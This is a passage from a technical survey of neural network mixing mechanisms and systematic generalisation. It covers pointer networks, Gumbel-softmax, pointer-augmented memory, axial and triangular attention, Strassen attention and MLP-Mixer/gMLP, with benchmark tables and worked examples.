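Copying also helps with rare words that are in the vocabulary. When summarising an article about the Nigerian politician Muhammadu Buhari, See and colleagues' network without a pointer replaced "thwart" with "destabilize", so the summary wrongly described a plan to destabilise Nigeria's economy. It also replaced Buhari's name with an "unknown word" marker. The pointer added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million, and raised its score for word overlap with human summaries from 31.3 to 36.4.

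CopyNet's most relevant test of recombination used 200 artificial rules, such as one that turns "a b c d **x** e f" into "c d **x** g". The researchers filled variables such as **x** with random strings of up to 15 symbols and split each rule's examples evenly between training and testing.

| What the rule does with its variables | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops x | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
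| Copies x | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Copies x twice | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| Copies x and drops y | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Copies x and y | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

The third row resembles SCAN's "twice", but every rule appeared in training filled in a hundred different ways, and any symbol could appear in any rule, so the test examples are new but of a familiar kind. Testing held-out combinations would have required keeping certain symbols out of certain rules during training.

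A network that mixes generating and copying may copy too much. In See and colleagues' network, the average value of the switch rose to 0.53 in training, so the network generated about half of the time, but the average was only 0.17 when it wrote its own summaries. It copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. See and colleagues think this happens because the network is given each correct previous word in training but has to rely on its own words afterwards. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suggests another cause, that the network learns to copy early in training and then gets too little practice in generating.

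### Soft and hard pointers

A soft pointer takes a weighted average of the values at the input positions, while a hard pointer selects exactly one position. A soft pointer can therefore return an answer that is not in the input, such as 6 when it splits its weight equally between the numbers 3 and 9.

Training a hard pointer is easy when the data includes the correct position. Training the original pointer network raises the softmax probability of the correct position, and the network picks a single position only when it produces its output. Training is difficult when a network must make a hard choice partway through its computation and the data includes only the final answer.

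Training adjusts parameters by following gradients, which measure how the error changes when a parameter changes slightly. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the network picks the highest, an operation called argmax. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.1 does not change the choice, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. The choice changes only when the second score overtakes the first. Even if the second position would have been better, training therefore has no gradient to follow towards it.

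*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) gets round this with random noise. For each position j, the network draws a number uⱼ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

which is called Gumbel noise. If πⱼ is the softmax probability of position j, then picking the position with the highest value of log πⱼ + gⱼ selects each position with exactly its own probability. To let gradients through, the method replaces this last choice with another softmax:

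yⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. The noise does not depend on the network's parameters, so gradients can pass through the scores as they would in any softmax.

If the random noise added to the scores 2, 1 and 0 is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3, and the second position ranks highest. The weights are then 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03 at a temperature of 1, and 0.05, 0.95 and almost zero at 0.1. The noise therefore makes the network favour different positions during training, and a low temperature brings each selection close to a hard choice of one position.

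At test time, a network can drop the noise and select the position with the highest score. The later layers then receive the contents of one position, whereas in training they received a blend. If the training temperature was high, those layers may not have learned to use an unblended input. A very low temperature reduces this mismatch but brings back some of the original problem, because the gradients become tiny for most draws and very large for a few.

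### Pointers in neural algorithmic reasoning

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out known algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, represents each input item as a node in a graph, and expresses many of the answers as pointers between nodes. In sorting, each node points to the item that should come just before it, so the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 has the answer 5→4, 4→3, 3→2, 2→1, with 1 pointing to itself. The network therefore does not need to output numbers. In a graph search, each node points to the node from which the search reached it (*SALSA-CLRS*, 2023).

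The networks are trained on graphs of 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64. They also learn to predict "hints", the intermediate states of the algorithm. In the first experiments, a network whose nodes all exchanged messages scored over 90% on most algorithms at the training size, but averaged 45.0% at the larger size. The best average, 50.8%, came from a network that used the pointers in the hints to decide which nodes should exchange messages. On sorting, these two networks scored only 11.8% and 15.5%, so being able to point to any node in a larger graph does not ensure that a network chooses the right one.

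Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined why the benchmark's standard network might fail. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it left to its place. The researchers trained the network on this algorithm and decoded its answer after each step. For 32 of 64 lists, the decoded answer was already sorted at step 4, although the real algorithm never finished before step 14. The network also predicted the hints poorly. These results suggest that the network wasn't using insertion sort, but they don't reveal which method it was using.

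Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that must convert its state back into discrete symbols after every step. Each position has one of six roles, such as "the item now moving left", and can exchange values only with its neighbours. A gate that decides whether to swap two values is soft in training and hard at test time. After training on lists of 16 items, the network correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 items.

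This network moves the values themselves instead of outputting pointers, but its roles mark particular positions, much as hard pointers would. The result also depends on a lot of built-in knowledge. The researchers gave the network the outcome of every comparison between neighbours and trained it on the correct roles at each step. Without an extra training signal indicating when an item had reached its place, accuracy was 0% even on lists of 16 items.

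The design follows Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), which reported perfect test scores on several algorithms and showed that the learned procedures could be proved correct for any input. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that their training supplies the correct discrete state at each step, so no gradient has to pass from one step to the next. Supplying these states is an alternative to Gumbel noise when the correct intermediate steps are known.

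### Pointers into memory

Some tasks need a pointer to move by position, regardless of content. To copy a list, for example, a pointer starts at the first item and moves one place at a time. This is hard for attention on long inputs. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested Transformers on reading the item at a given position, and average accuracy was 60% at ten times the training length. It found errors in the attention scores that grow with the position, including one that grows with the square of the position. Stopping this quadratic error from growing with input length raised accuracy to 85%.

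In *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) separated positions from content. Their memory, PANM, gives each input item a binary address. A small recurrent network computes the next address from the current one without seeing the items, so unfamiliar content can't affect its output. The main network then reads the item at that address and can use that item to search for related ones by content.

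The first address is random for each training example, so short lists can together cover all 1,024 addresses. The random labels in Li and McClelland's Transformers work similarly.

Le and colleagues trained networks on lists of up to nine or ten digits. Guessing would get about 10% of the digits right.

| Network | Copying 20 digits | Copying 80 digits | Sorting 21 digits by priority | Sorting 81 digits by priority |
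|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANM | 84% | 36% | 86% | 27% |
| Pointer network (altered) | 52% | 20% | 43% | 19% |
| LSTM with content attention | 53% | 22% | 57% | 22% |
| Transformer | 16% | 11% | 21% | 14% |

PANM did best but was far from learning to copy lists of any length. Its pointers are soft mixtures of addresses, and Le and colleagues found that they were sometimes blurred, with errors building up from step to step.

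The comparison also disadvantages the other networks. The training data gave the correct digits but not their positions, so the researchers changed the pointer network to output a weighted average of the input digits. This removed the original's defining feature, the selection of a single input. The Transformer baseline was also weak, and its score fell from 100% on nine digits to 20% on ten. Transformers with better position encodings, and related designs, can perform much better. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), the best of them reach 75.1% on a benchmark test of duplicating sequences.

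PANM can also write symbols that are not in its input, so Le and colleagues could test it on SCAN's length splits. When training outputs had at most 25 actions, PANM got 100% of the longer commands right, compared with 71% for the best of Csordás and colleagues' Transformers. The scores were 47% and 12% with a limit of 24 actions, and 22% and 20% with the original limit of 22. A network could get about 20% on that last test from the commands that are merely longer, and PANM scored little more than that.

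## Axial and triangular attention: mixing along one index at a time

In axial attention, each cell of a grid attends only to its own row in one pass and only to its own column in the next. This restricts which positions can have attention weights, whereas a pointer network changes how the weights are used. *Axial Attention in Multidimensional Transformers* (Ho, Kalchbrenner and colleagues, 2019) named the method and used it to generate images and video. Ordinary self-attention takes a great deal of computation on such data because it compares every cell with every other.

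### Rows, then columns

A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 cells, so full attention computes 1,024² = 1,048,576 scores. Row attention treats each row as a separate sequence of 32 tokens. It computes 32² = 1,024 scores per row, or 32,768 in all, and column attention computes the same number. The two passes compute 65,536 scores, a sixteenth as many as full attention. For an S × S grid the saving is a factor of S/2, or 128 on a 256 × 256 grid.

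One row pass and one column pass are enough to connect any two cells. For example, to get information from row 7, column 1 to row 2, column 5, the row pass moves it along row 7 to column 5, and the column pass then moves it up column 5 to row 2. When the row pass comes first, the information can only travel through the cell in row 7, column 5.

A single row pass can't express dependencies between rows. Ho and colleagues note that an image generator with only row attention would be a separate generator for each row. For example, suppose the training images have two pixels, one above the other, that are both black half the time and both white the other half. A row-only generator can learn that each pixel is black half the time, but it samples the two colours independently, so half of its images would have one pixel of each colour.

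Even two axial passes can do less than full attention, where the weight between two cells depends on the contents of both. Suppose a red cell in row 2, column 5 has to find the red cell in row 7. In the first row pass, the intermediate cell at row 7, column 5 attends to its row before it has received any information from row 2, so it can't search for red specifically. It can pass on a summary of the whole row, but this gets harder as rows get longer. Otherwise the network needs more passes to send the colour down column 5, search row 7 and return the result.

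Axial attention therefore has an inductive bias towards relations along an axis. The architecture determines which cells share a row, whereas in full attention this information has to come from position encodings. All rows also use the same matrices, so a content-based rule learned in one row can be applied in the others. But information takes two passes to move between diagonally adjacent cells and only one to move between the two ends of a row.

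On 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 ImageNet images, Ho and colleagues' generator needed 3.76 and 3.44 bits to encode each colour value (lower is better). The best earlier attention-based generators needed 3.77 and 3.44, so restricting attention to the axes did not visibly worsen the results. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), axial versions of an image classifier did better than the plain versions, but each axial block had an extra MLP and took more computation, so the gain may not come from the attention pattern.

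### Tables of samples and variables

In a data table, each row is a sample, such as a patient, and each column is a variable, such as blood pressure. The order of the rows and columns usually carries no information. Without position encodings, axial attention is equivariant to reordering either one, and the sizes of its learned weight matrices don't depend on the size of the table. A trained network can therefore accept tables with more samples or variables than those it was trained on, although this doesn't guarantee good answers.

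Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, used this design to work out which variables in a table directly affect which others. Their network, AVICI, has eight layers. In each layer, a cell first attends to the other variables in its sample and then to the same variable in the other samples. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over samples, which leaves one vector per variable. It turns each of these into two vectors, u for the variable as a cause and v for it as an effect, and computes

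P(i affects j) = σ(τ uᵢ·vⱼ + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ and b are learned. Shuffling the samples leaves the answer unchanged, and shuffling the variables shuffles the predicted links in the same way.

Each training table had 200 samples and up to 50 variables. For the largest tables, full attention over all 10,000 cells would require 100 million scores per layer, while the two axial passes require 2.5 million. Lorch and colleagues found that predictions kept improving as the number of samples rose above 200 and worsened only gradually as the number of variables rose above 50, so the network generalised to some extent to larger tables along both axes.

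They also tested the network under distribution shift, using test tables with new types of causal graph, functions with parameters outside the usual training range, and different kinds of random noise. The scores below are for non-linear functions and measure how well the network ranks real links above false ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Both axes, 8 layers | 0.972 | 0.650 |
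| Both axes, 4 layers | 0.937 | 0.566 |
| Both axes, 1 layer | 0.635 | 0.242 |
| Attention between variables only | 0.552 | 0.209 |
| Attention between samples only | 0.256 | 0.078 |

Attending along both axes matters. The network that attended only between variables had as many attention steps as the full network, but it didn't combine the samples until the end.

Lorch and colleagues call their networks highly robust to shift, which is generous given a fall from 0.972 to 0.650. AVICI still beat the older methods on the shifted data, even though the researchers had tuned those methods on data from the shifted source. With non-linear functions and no experimental interventions, AVICI scored 0.618 on a measure that balances missed links against false ones, and the best older method scored 0.476. On simulated gene activity without interventions, AVICI scored zero on the same measure. With interventions,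 it scored 0.338 and the best alternative scored 0.092.

Some loss under shift is expected. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, explain that different causal processes can produce identical observational data, however much is collected. The network must then choose between them using what it learned from the training simulator, just as a learner of the toy language must choose between rules that fit all five training commands. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) tested CSIvA, another network for this task, and found that it generalised unreliably to new kinds of noise and that it was hard to predict when it would succeed.

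TabPFN is a network that fills in missing values in one column of a table, such as a diagnosis. It receives rows with and without that value and predicts the missing ones in a single run, with no further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which was trained on about 100 million synthetic tables. Each cell attends to the other cells in its row and then to those in its column. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, this version beat earlier methods by a wide margin, even when those had been tuned for hours.

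How much computation axial attention saves depends on the shape of the table. If every cell is a token, a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns requires 100 million scores for attention within rows and 10 billion for attention within columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), alternating between the axes improved accuracy but required too much computation on large tables. TabPFN-3 therefore compresses each row into one vector before comparing rows, and handles up to a million rows. It also rescales its attention queries by input length to counteract softmax attention's tendency to spread its weights too evenly over large inputs.

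Tabular models of both designs do worse under distribution shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on real data, for example by training on children from some income groups and testing on others. Their scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Mitra had the largest drop on a test with a changed mix of outcomes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists it as alternating between axes, like TabPFN's second version, so the axial design by itself doesn't make a model robust. Loza and colleagues also compare models trained on real and synthetic tables, but they count TabPFN as trained on real ones, which contradicts its developers' accounts.

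One reason for these losses is the training procedure. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that the rows with answers and the rows without them always come from the same synthetic process, so the network never trains on a difference between them. Retraining TabPFN on synthetic data that drifts over time did not close the gap on their 14 datasets, and it made the results measurably worse on three.

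All these tests change the source of the data. None trains pure axial attention and full attention on the same data and compares them on held-out combinations, so they leave open whether axial attention helps with systematic generalisation. Axial pointer networks have been tested on held-out combinations, but they use the attention weights to choose which pixels to copy.

### Triangular attention and "mother of brother"

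Suppose both axes of a grid stand for the same list of people, so that cell (i, j) describes how person j is related to person i. If Ada's brother is Ben and Ben's mother is Cara, cell (Ada, Ben) contains "brother" and cell (Ben, Cara) contains "mother". The network should fill in cell (Ada, Cara) by combining the two, a step called relation composition.

Axial attention is poorly suited to combining two relations through a shared person. Reading Ada's row shows that Ada has a brother, and reading Cara's column shows that Cara is somebody's mother, but both would also be true if Cara's child were someone other than Ada's brother. The network has to check that the brother and the child are the same person, which it can do only if the cells' vectors also encode people's identities.

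Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, built the check into the attention step. Their network keeps a vector xᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of items. To update the pair (i, j), triangular attention goes through every possible go-between l and looks at the pairs (i, l) and (l, j) together:

sᵢₗⱼ = (W_Q xᵢₗ) · (W_K xₗⱼ) / √d

(αᵢ₁ⱼ, αᵢ₂ⱼ, …) = softmax(sᵢ₁ⱼ, sᵢ₂ⱼ, …)

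vᵢₗⱼ = V₁xᵢₗ ⊙ V₂xₗⱼ

aᵢⱼ = W_O Σₗ αᵢₗⱼ vᵢₗⱼ

The query comes from one side of the triangle and the key from the other. The value is the entry-by-entry product of the two sides, so an entry can be large only if both sides contribute to it.

The following example uses invented numbers. The first entry of each value stands for "mother of a sibling" and the second for "wife of a sibling". Ada has a second brother, Dan, whose relation to Cara is unknown. Cara is the wife of Eve, whose relation to Ada is unknown.

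| Go-between | Relation to Ada | Cara's relation to go-between | V₁ side | V₂ side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | brother | mother | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dan | brother | unknown | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Eve | unknown | wife | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

If Ben gets a score of 4 and everyone else, including Ada and Cara, gets 0, Ben's weight is 0.93 and the result is (0.93, 0). The MLP that follows can then write "mother" into the cell (Ada, Cara).

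People's names appear only as indices, so whatever the network learns about brothers and mothers applies to any three people. This is a strong form of systematicity, but it doesn't extend to relations. If "sister" and "mother" never occurred together in training, the network would still need to have learned similar vectors for "sister" and "brother" to answer correctly.

Repeating the update handles longer chains. One layer can join two relations and a second can join two of the results, so in principle four layers are enough for a chain of up to 16 relations.

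### What the Edge Transformer can generalise to

CLUTRR tests whether a network can infer how two people are related from a chain of other family relations. Bergen and colleagues trained networks on short chains, tested them on chains of up to ten relations and found that the Edge Transformer beat all the others by a wide margin. They also tested altered versions of the Edge Transformer, including one in which the value used only the pair (i, l) and another in which the score used the pair (i, j) instead of (l, j).

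| Version | Trained on 2–3, tested on 6 | Trained on 2–3, tested on 10 | Trained on 2–4, tested on 6 | Trained on 2–4, tested on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 82.0% | 58.1% | 98.1% | 92.1% |
| Separate weights for each layer | 78.9% | 55.3% | 98.2% | 90.2% |
| Value from one side only | 54.4% | 30.7% | 92.6% | 75.2% |
| Score without (l, j) | 84.4% | 51.4% | 95.9% | 78.7% |

Multiplying the two sides in the value helps, especially when the training chains are very short. CLUTRR mainly measures length generalisation, since every chain in the table is longer than any in training, though Bergen and colleagues present it as a test of systematic generalisation. Networks trained on chains of two to four relations also did far better on long chains than those trained on two or three, despite having only 15,000 examples rather than 35,000.

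A test closer to recombination used the three hard splits of CFQ. The network produced a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on. The scores below are the percentages of sentences in each split with every link correct.

| Network | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (two-way LSTM) | 96.6% | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| Transformer | 75.3% | 59.3% | 48.0% |
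| Universal Transformer | 80.1% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Edge Transformer | 97.4% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The altered versions suggest that triangles explain only part of this success. On the third split, taking the value from one side lowered the score from 89.1% to 84.5%, and changing the attention score lowered it to 88.1%. Giving each layer its own weights lowered it to 37.2%, worse than the ordinary Transformer. Sharing weights isn't enough on its own, since the Universal Transformer also shares them and scored only 59.4%. A vector for each pair probably helps a lot in this task, because the network can read the link between two words directly from that vector, while the other Transformers have to reconstruct it from two separate word vectors.

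On COGS, the Edge Transformer got 87.4% of the test sentences right. It used the same tags as Ontañón and colleagues' best tagging network, which scored 78.4%, so the output format can't account for the gain. Bergen and colleagues hadn't tuned their network for COGS. But the version that took values from only one side of the triangle scored 87.8%, so multiplying the two sides was unnecessary on COGS. No version removed both triangular parts at once, and either may make up for the loss of the other.

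The Edge Transformer's advantage was much smaller when it had to write a database query for each CFQ question, one token at a time. It averaged 24.7% over the three splits, compared with 21.3% for the Universal Transformer. This fits the earlier finding that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks comes from writing out the answer.

Triangular attention also requires a lot of computation. With n words, there are n² pairs and n go-betweens for each, so the computation grows with n³. A hundred words require a million scores per head, compared with 10,000 in ordinary attention. Bergen and colleagues considered about a hundred items practical on the hardware of the time. For the query-writing task, they had to drop training examples with queries longer than 50 tokens, and training still took one to two days on four GPUs.

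### What one layer of ordinary attention cannot do

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that a small one-layer Transformer cannot solve some tasks involving three tokens. They began with three tasks.

In function composition, the network receives a number x and the values of two functions, g and h, and must output h(g(x)). If x = 2, g(2) = 5 and h(5) = 3, the answer is 3.

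Relation composition is the "mother of brother" problem with yes-or-no relations. Given two tables A and B, the network must determine for each pair (i, j) whether some k makes both Aᵢₖ and Bₖⱼ true. If both tables record which researchers have written papers together, the output marks the pairs who share a co-author.

In Match3, the input is a list of whole numbers. For each number, the network must decide whether that number and two entries from the list add up to a multiple of a fixed number m.

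For all three tasks, a one-layer Transformer with ordinary attention provably needs its vector size, number of heads or MLP size to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length n. An earlier proof for function composition assumed that the network stores numbers with limited precision, but the new proof holds even for infinite precision.

Function composition is difficult because the token for x has to find the right entry in the list for h before it contains g(x), so its query can't depend on g(x).

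To turn this into a proof, Kozachinskiy and colleagues fix x = 1 and ask only whether h(g(1)) equals 1. The output of an attention head is one sum divided by another. Each sum splits into a part that depends on g(1), a part that depends on the list for h, and a constant. All the information about h therefore reaches the answer through a few sums that do not depend on g(1).

We can then treat h as the settings of a classifier that receives g(1) and answers yes or no. By choosing h, we can produce any pattern of answers over the n possible values of g(1). With n = 3, for example, setting h(1), h(2) and h(3) to 1, 2 and 1 gives yes, no, yes. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of answers, so here it is at least n. A theorem limits the VC dimension of classifiers built from a given number of parameters and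 arithmetic steps, and a small one-layer network has too few of both to reach n.

We can infer little about deeper networks from these bounds. Two layers can solve function composition, because the first can fetch g(x) and the second can use it as a query. This matches the results on RefEx, where commands relating two objects needed a second layer. For relation composition, Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no solution with any fixed number of layers, but they don't prove that none exists. The bounds also describe growth as n increases, so they don't rule out a one-layer network of ordinary size on short inputs.

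The bounds also do not explain failures on held-out combinations such as "jump twice", where a network may be able to represent the right rule but learn a different one.

### Attending to three tokens at once

One way to solve these tasks in a single layer is to score triplets of tokens. Third-order attention, which Sanford and colleagues proposed in 2023, multiplies one vector from each token in the triplet, entry by entry, and adds up the results. With 1,000 tokens, this means a billion scores. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' Strassen attention uses only products of pairs:

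sᵢⱼₖ = (fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ + hₖ·fᵢ) / √d

where f, g and h are three vectors computed from each token. The softmax runs over all pairs (j, k), and the value for each pair is the entry-by-entry product of a vector from j and a vector from k.

In function composition, this lets the head follow both links at once. For x = 2, the vectors can give the highest score to the one pair where j is the entry for g(2) and k is the entry for h(g(2)).

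The saving comes from a property of exponentials. Since exp(a + b + c) = exp(a) exp(b) exp(c), the softmax needs sums of the form

Σⱼ Σₖ Xᵢⱼ Yⱼₖ Zₖᵢ

where X, Y and Z are tables of pairwise exponentials. This is an entry on the diagonal of the matrix product XYZ, so the network never has to list the triplets. The name recalls Volker Strassen, who discovered that multiplying two n × n matrices takes fewer than n³ steps. The best known exponent is about 2.37.

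A fourth task, which separates Strassen attention from triangular attention, is to decide whether two researchers have co-authors who are different people at the same university. Triangular attention can only connect the two researchers through the same person, while Strassen attention can compare the universities of two different people. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one small layer can't solve this task, even with a mixture of ordinary and triangular heads.

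In the table, "yes" and "no" refer to proofs about one layer of limited size, and "in tests" means that a trained network reached high accuracy.

| Attention | Function composition | Relation composition | Match3 | Same university | Time for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no | no | n² |
| Triangular | needs pairs as input | yes | needs pairs as input | no | n^1.5 if the tokens are already pairs, n³ for a sequence |
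| Third-order | in tests | in tests | yes | in tests | n³ |
| Strassen | yes | yes | yes | yes | about n^2.37 |

The exponent of 2.37 overstates the practical gain, because the algorithms that achieve it are useful only for enormous matrices. Strassen attention is probably faster in practice mainly because GPUs are very good at ordinary matrix multiplication. In the researchers' measurements, both Strassen and third-order attention reached hardware limits at about 1,600 tokens, but Strassen attention did so with vectors of 512 entries and third-order attention with vectors of only 64 or 128.

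The proofs of what Strassen attention can do use parameters that get larger as n grows, to keep the softmax sharp. They therefore show only that a suitable network exists for each input length, not that a network trained on short inputs would work on long ones.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues then trained one-layer networks on simplified versions of the four tasks, with 50,000 examples each. Function composition used lists of 25 to 30 numbers, and relation composition used groups of six to eight people. Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on all four tasks, and Strassen attention trained faster and more steadily. Ordinary attention did much worse. Triangular attention was the fastest to learn relation composition, because its structure matches the task exactly.

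The test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, with no held-out combinations or longer inputs, so the experiments measure whether a network can learn a task. The Match3 test was also easier than it looks. The researchers made about 90% of the examples by reordering the others and then split the whole set at random, so most test lists were probably rearrangements of training lists.

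## MLP-Mixer and gated MLPs: mixing by fixed position

Axial and triangular attention limit which positions can exchange information but still compute the attention weights from the tokens' contents. MLP mixing learns its weights in training and applies the same ones to every input. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) built an image classifier this way and found it could nearly match the best attention-based ones.

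### One MLP across positions, another across features

MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. In a mid-sized version, a 224 × 224 image becomes a table X with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns, one per feature. Each layer updates the columns and then the rows:

U[·, c] = X[·, c] + W₂ φ(W₁ X[·, c])  for each feature c

Y[i, ·] = U[i, ·] + W₄ φ(W₃ U[i, ·])  for each position i

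The four Ws are matrices of learned weights, and φ is a smooth version of ReLU. The formulas omit a normalisation step. The column update mixes the tokens. It takes the values of one feature at all 196 positions, maps them to 384 numbers with W₁, then maps those back to 196 with W₂. All 768 features share the same W₁ and W₂, and giving each feature its own brought no noticeable improvement. The row update is the same kind of per-token MLP as in a Transformer.

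Each position has its own column in W₁ and its own row in W₂, so the network needs no position encodings. It also has no built-in preference for neighbouring patches. When Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the patches of every image in the same way before training, a Mixer learned just as well, while a ResNet did much worse. Reordering the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ cancels the shuffle. A trained Mixer still depends on the patch order used in training, because shuffling the patches only at test time would pair patches with weights learned for other positions.

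A model with such weak built-in assumptions needs a lot of data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, a Mixer classified 76.4% of test images correctly. A similar Vision Transformer, which applies self-attention to patches, classified 79.7% correctly, although both models fitted the training images about equally well. With 300 million images for pretraining, the largest Mixer reached 87.9% and the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.6%, but the Mixer ran about 2.5 times as fast.

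### What the gate adds

gMLP, which Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, introduced, mixes positions with a single matrix and then multiplies. Its spatial gating unit splits the features of each token into two halves, u and v, and computes

sᵢ = uᵢ ⊙ (bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ)

where W is an n × n table of learned weights for n positions and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training starts with W close to zero and every bᵢ equal to one, so at first each token keeps its own u and ignores the others.

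The multiplication makes the effect of incoming information depend on the token's own content. Suppose an entry of uᵢ is 1 when the token at position i is "twice", and the matching entry of the mixed sum is 1 when the token before it is "jump". Their product is 1 only when "jump" comes directly before "twice". Adding the two entries would give 1 if only one word were present and 2 if both were, so a later layer would have to separate the cases.

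The gate is still less selective than attention. It multiplies the whole sum that arrives at position i, so it can't use content to favour one source position over another. Attention can, because it computes the weight for each source position j by comparing the contents of i and j before summing.

Liu and colleagues compared these steps in networks of 92 to 112 million parameters that predicted hidden words in English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates for each hidden word, so lower is better.

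| Mixing step | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Self-attention with relative positions | 4.26 |
| gMLP, one half multiplied by the other | 4.35 |
| gMLP, multiplication without the split | 4.53 |
| gMLP, addition instead of multiplication | 4.97 |
| gMLP, fixed mixing alone | 5.14 |
| MLP-Mixer | 5.34 |
| Transformer whose attention weights depend only on distance | 5.64 |

A low perplexity did not guarantee good results on every language task. A gMLP scored 94.2% at judging the sentiment of single sentences, and a similar Transformer scored 93.8%. But when answering questions about a passage, the gMLP scored 70.1 and the Transformer 78.6. Adding one small attention head to each gMLP layer raised its score to 80.9. Liu and colleagues suspect that attention helps match words in one text with words in another. A fixed matrix is poorly suited to this because the matching words can be anywhere. A much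 larger gMLP scored 82.1 without attention, but it had 941 million parameters, while a Transformer with 336 million scored 81.0.

### Swapping two tokens

In the earlier example, the attention head updated "twice" in "jump left twice" with weights of 0.67 on "jump", 0.24 on "left" and 0.09 on "twice" itself. The words' values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), respectively. To compare this head with a fixed mixer that happens to have the same three weights, we can swap the first two words.

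| Input | Mixing | Weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 | Output at "twice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| jump left twice | attention | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (6.7, 2.4) |
| left jump twice | attention | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | (6.7, 2.4) |
| jump left twice | fixed | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (6.7, 2.4) |
| left jump twice | fixed | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (2.4, 6.7) |

Without position encodings, the attention weights depend only on the words, so "twice" still gets most of its input from "jump". With fixed weights, which are tied to positions, it now gets most of its input from "left". A real Mixer is a little more flexible because the non-linear function between W₁ and W₂ lets one position's influence on another vary with content, but its parameters are still tied to positions.

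Attention therefore shares what it learns across positions but not necessarily across words. A fixed table gives any verb in position 1 the same weight, which suits the rule for "twice", but what it learns in one position does not necessarily carry over to another. If "twice" appears only in position 2 during training, nothing in training teaches the network to handle it correctly in position 8.

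In *HyperMixer*, Mai, Pannatier and colleagues (2022) say that MLP-Mixer "lacks systematicity" for this reason. They tested the effect on sequences containing pairs of matching shapes, where the network had to output the average height of each pair. A Mixer learned the task but needed five to ten times as much training data as self-attention to reach the same error. The experiment did not hold out any combinations, so this result shows a difference in sample efficiency.

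Their own network, HyperMixer, uses a small MLP to compute each token's mixing weights from the token itself. All positions share this MLP, so the weights move with the tokens and the input can have any length. HyperMixer needed even less data than self-attention on the shapes. When small networks without pretraining judged whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, HyperMixer scored 78.0% on validation data, a Mixer 68.1% and a Transformer 67.3%. The ordinary Mixer's similar score to the Transformer suggests that tying weights to positions need not hurt much when the test resembles the training data.

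A fixed mixer can also learn some weight sharing from data. Liu and colleagues found that the matrices in gMLPs trained on text had nearly constant diagonals, so each weight depended almost entirely on the offset between two positions. Forcing the diagonals to be constant did not reduce accuracy, and for 128 tokens it cuts each matrix from 16,384 separate weights to 255. The network can then apply a rule such as "read the previous word" at every position, but it still can't search for a particular word.

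### Why longer inputs need new weights

In its general form, gMLP's table has n² weights for an input of n tokens, so going from 128 tokens to 512 raises the number per layer from 16,384 to 262,144, while attention's weight matrices stay the same size. A Mixer's two tables grow only in proportion to the input length if the number of hidden units between them is fixed.

Neither network can directly accept an input longer than the one it was built for, because the extra positions have no weights. Padding every input to some maximum length lets the network accept longer inputs but doesn't train it to process them, because the weights for positions that held only padding in training were never trained on real tokens.

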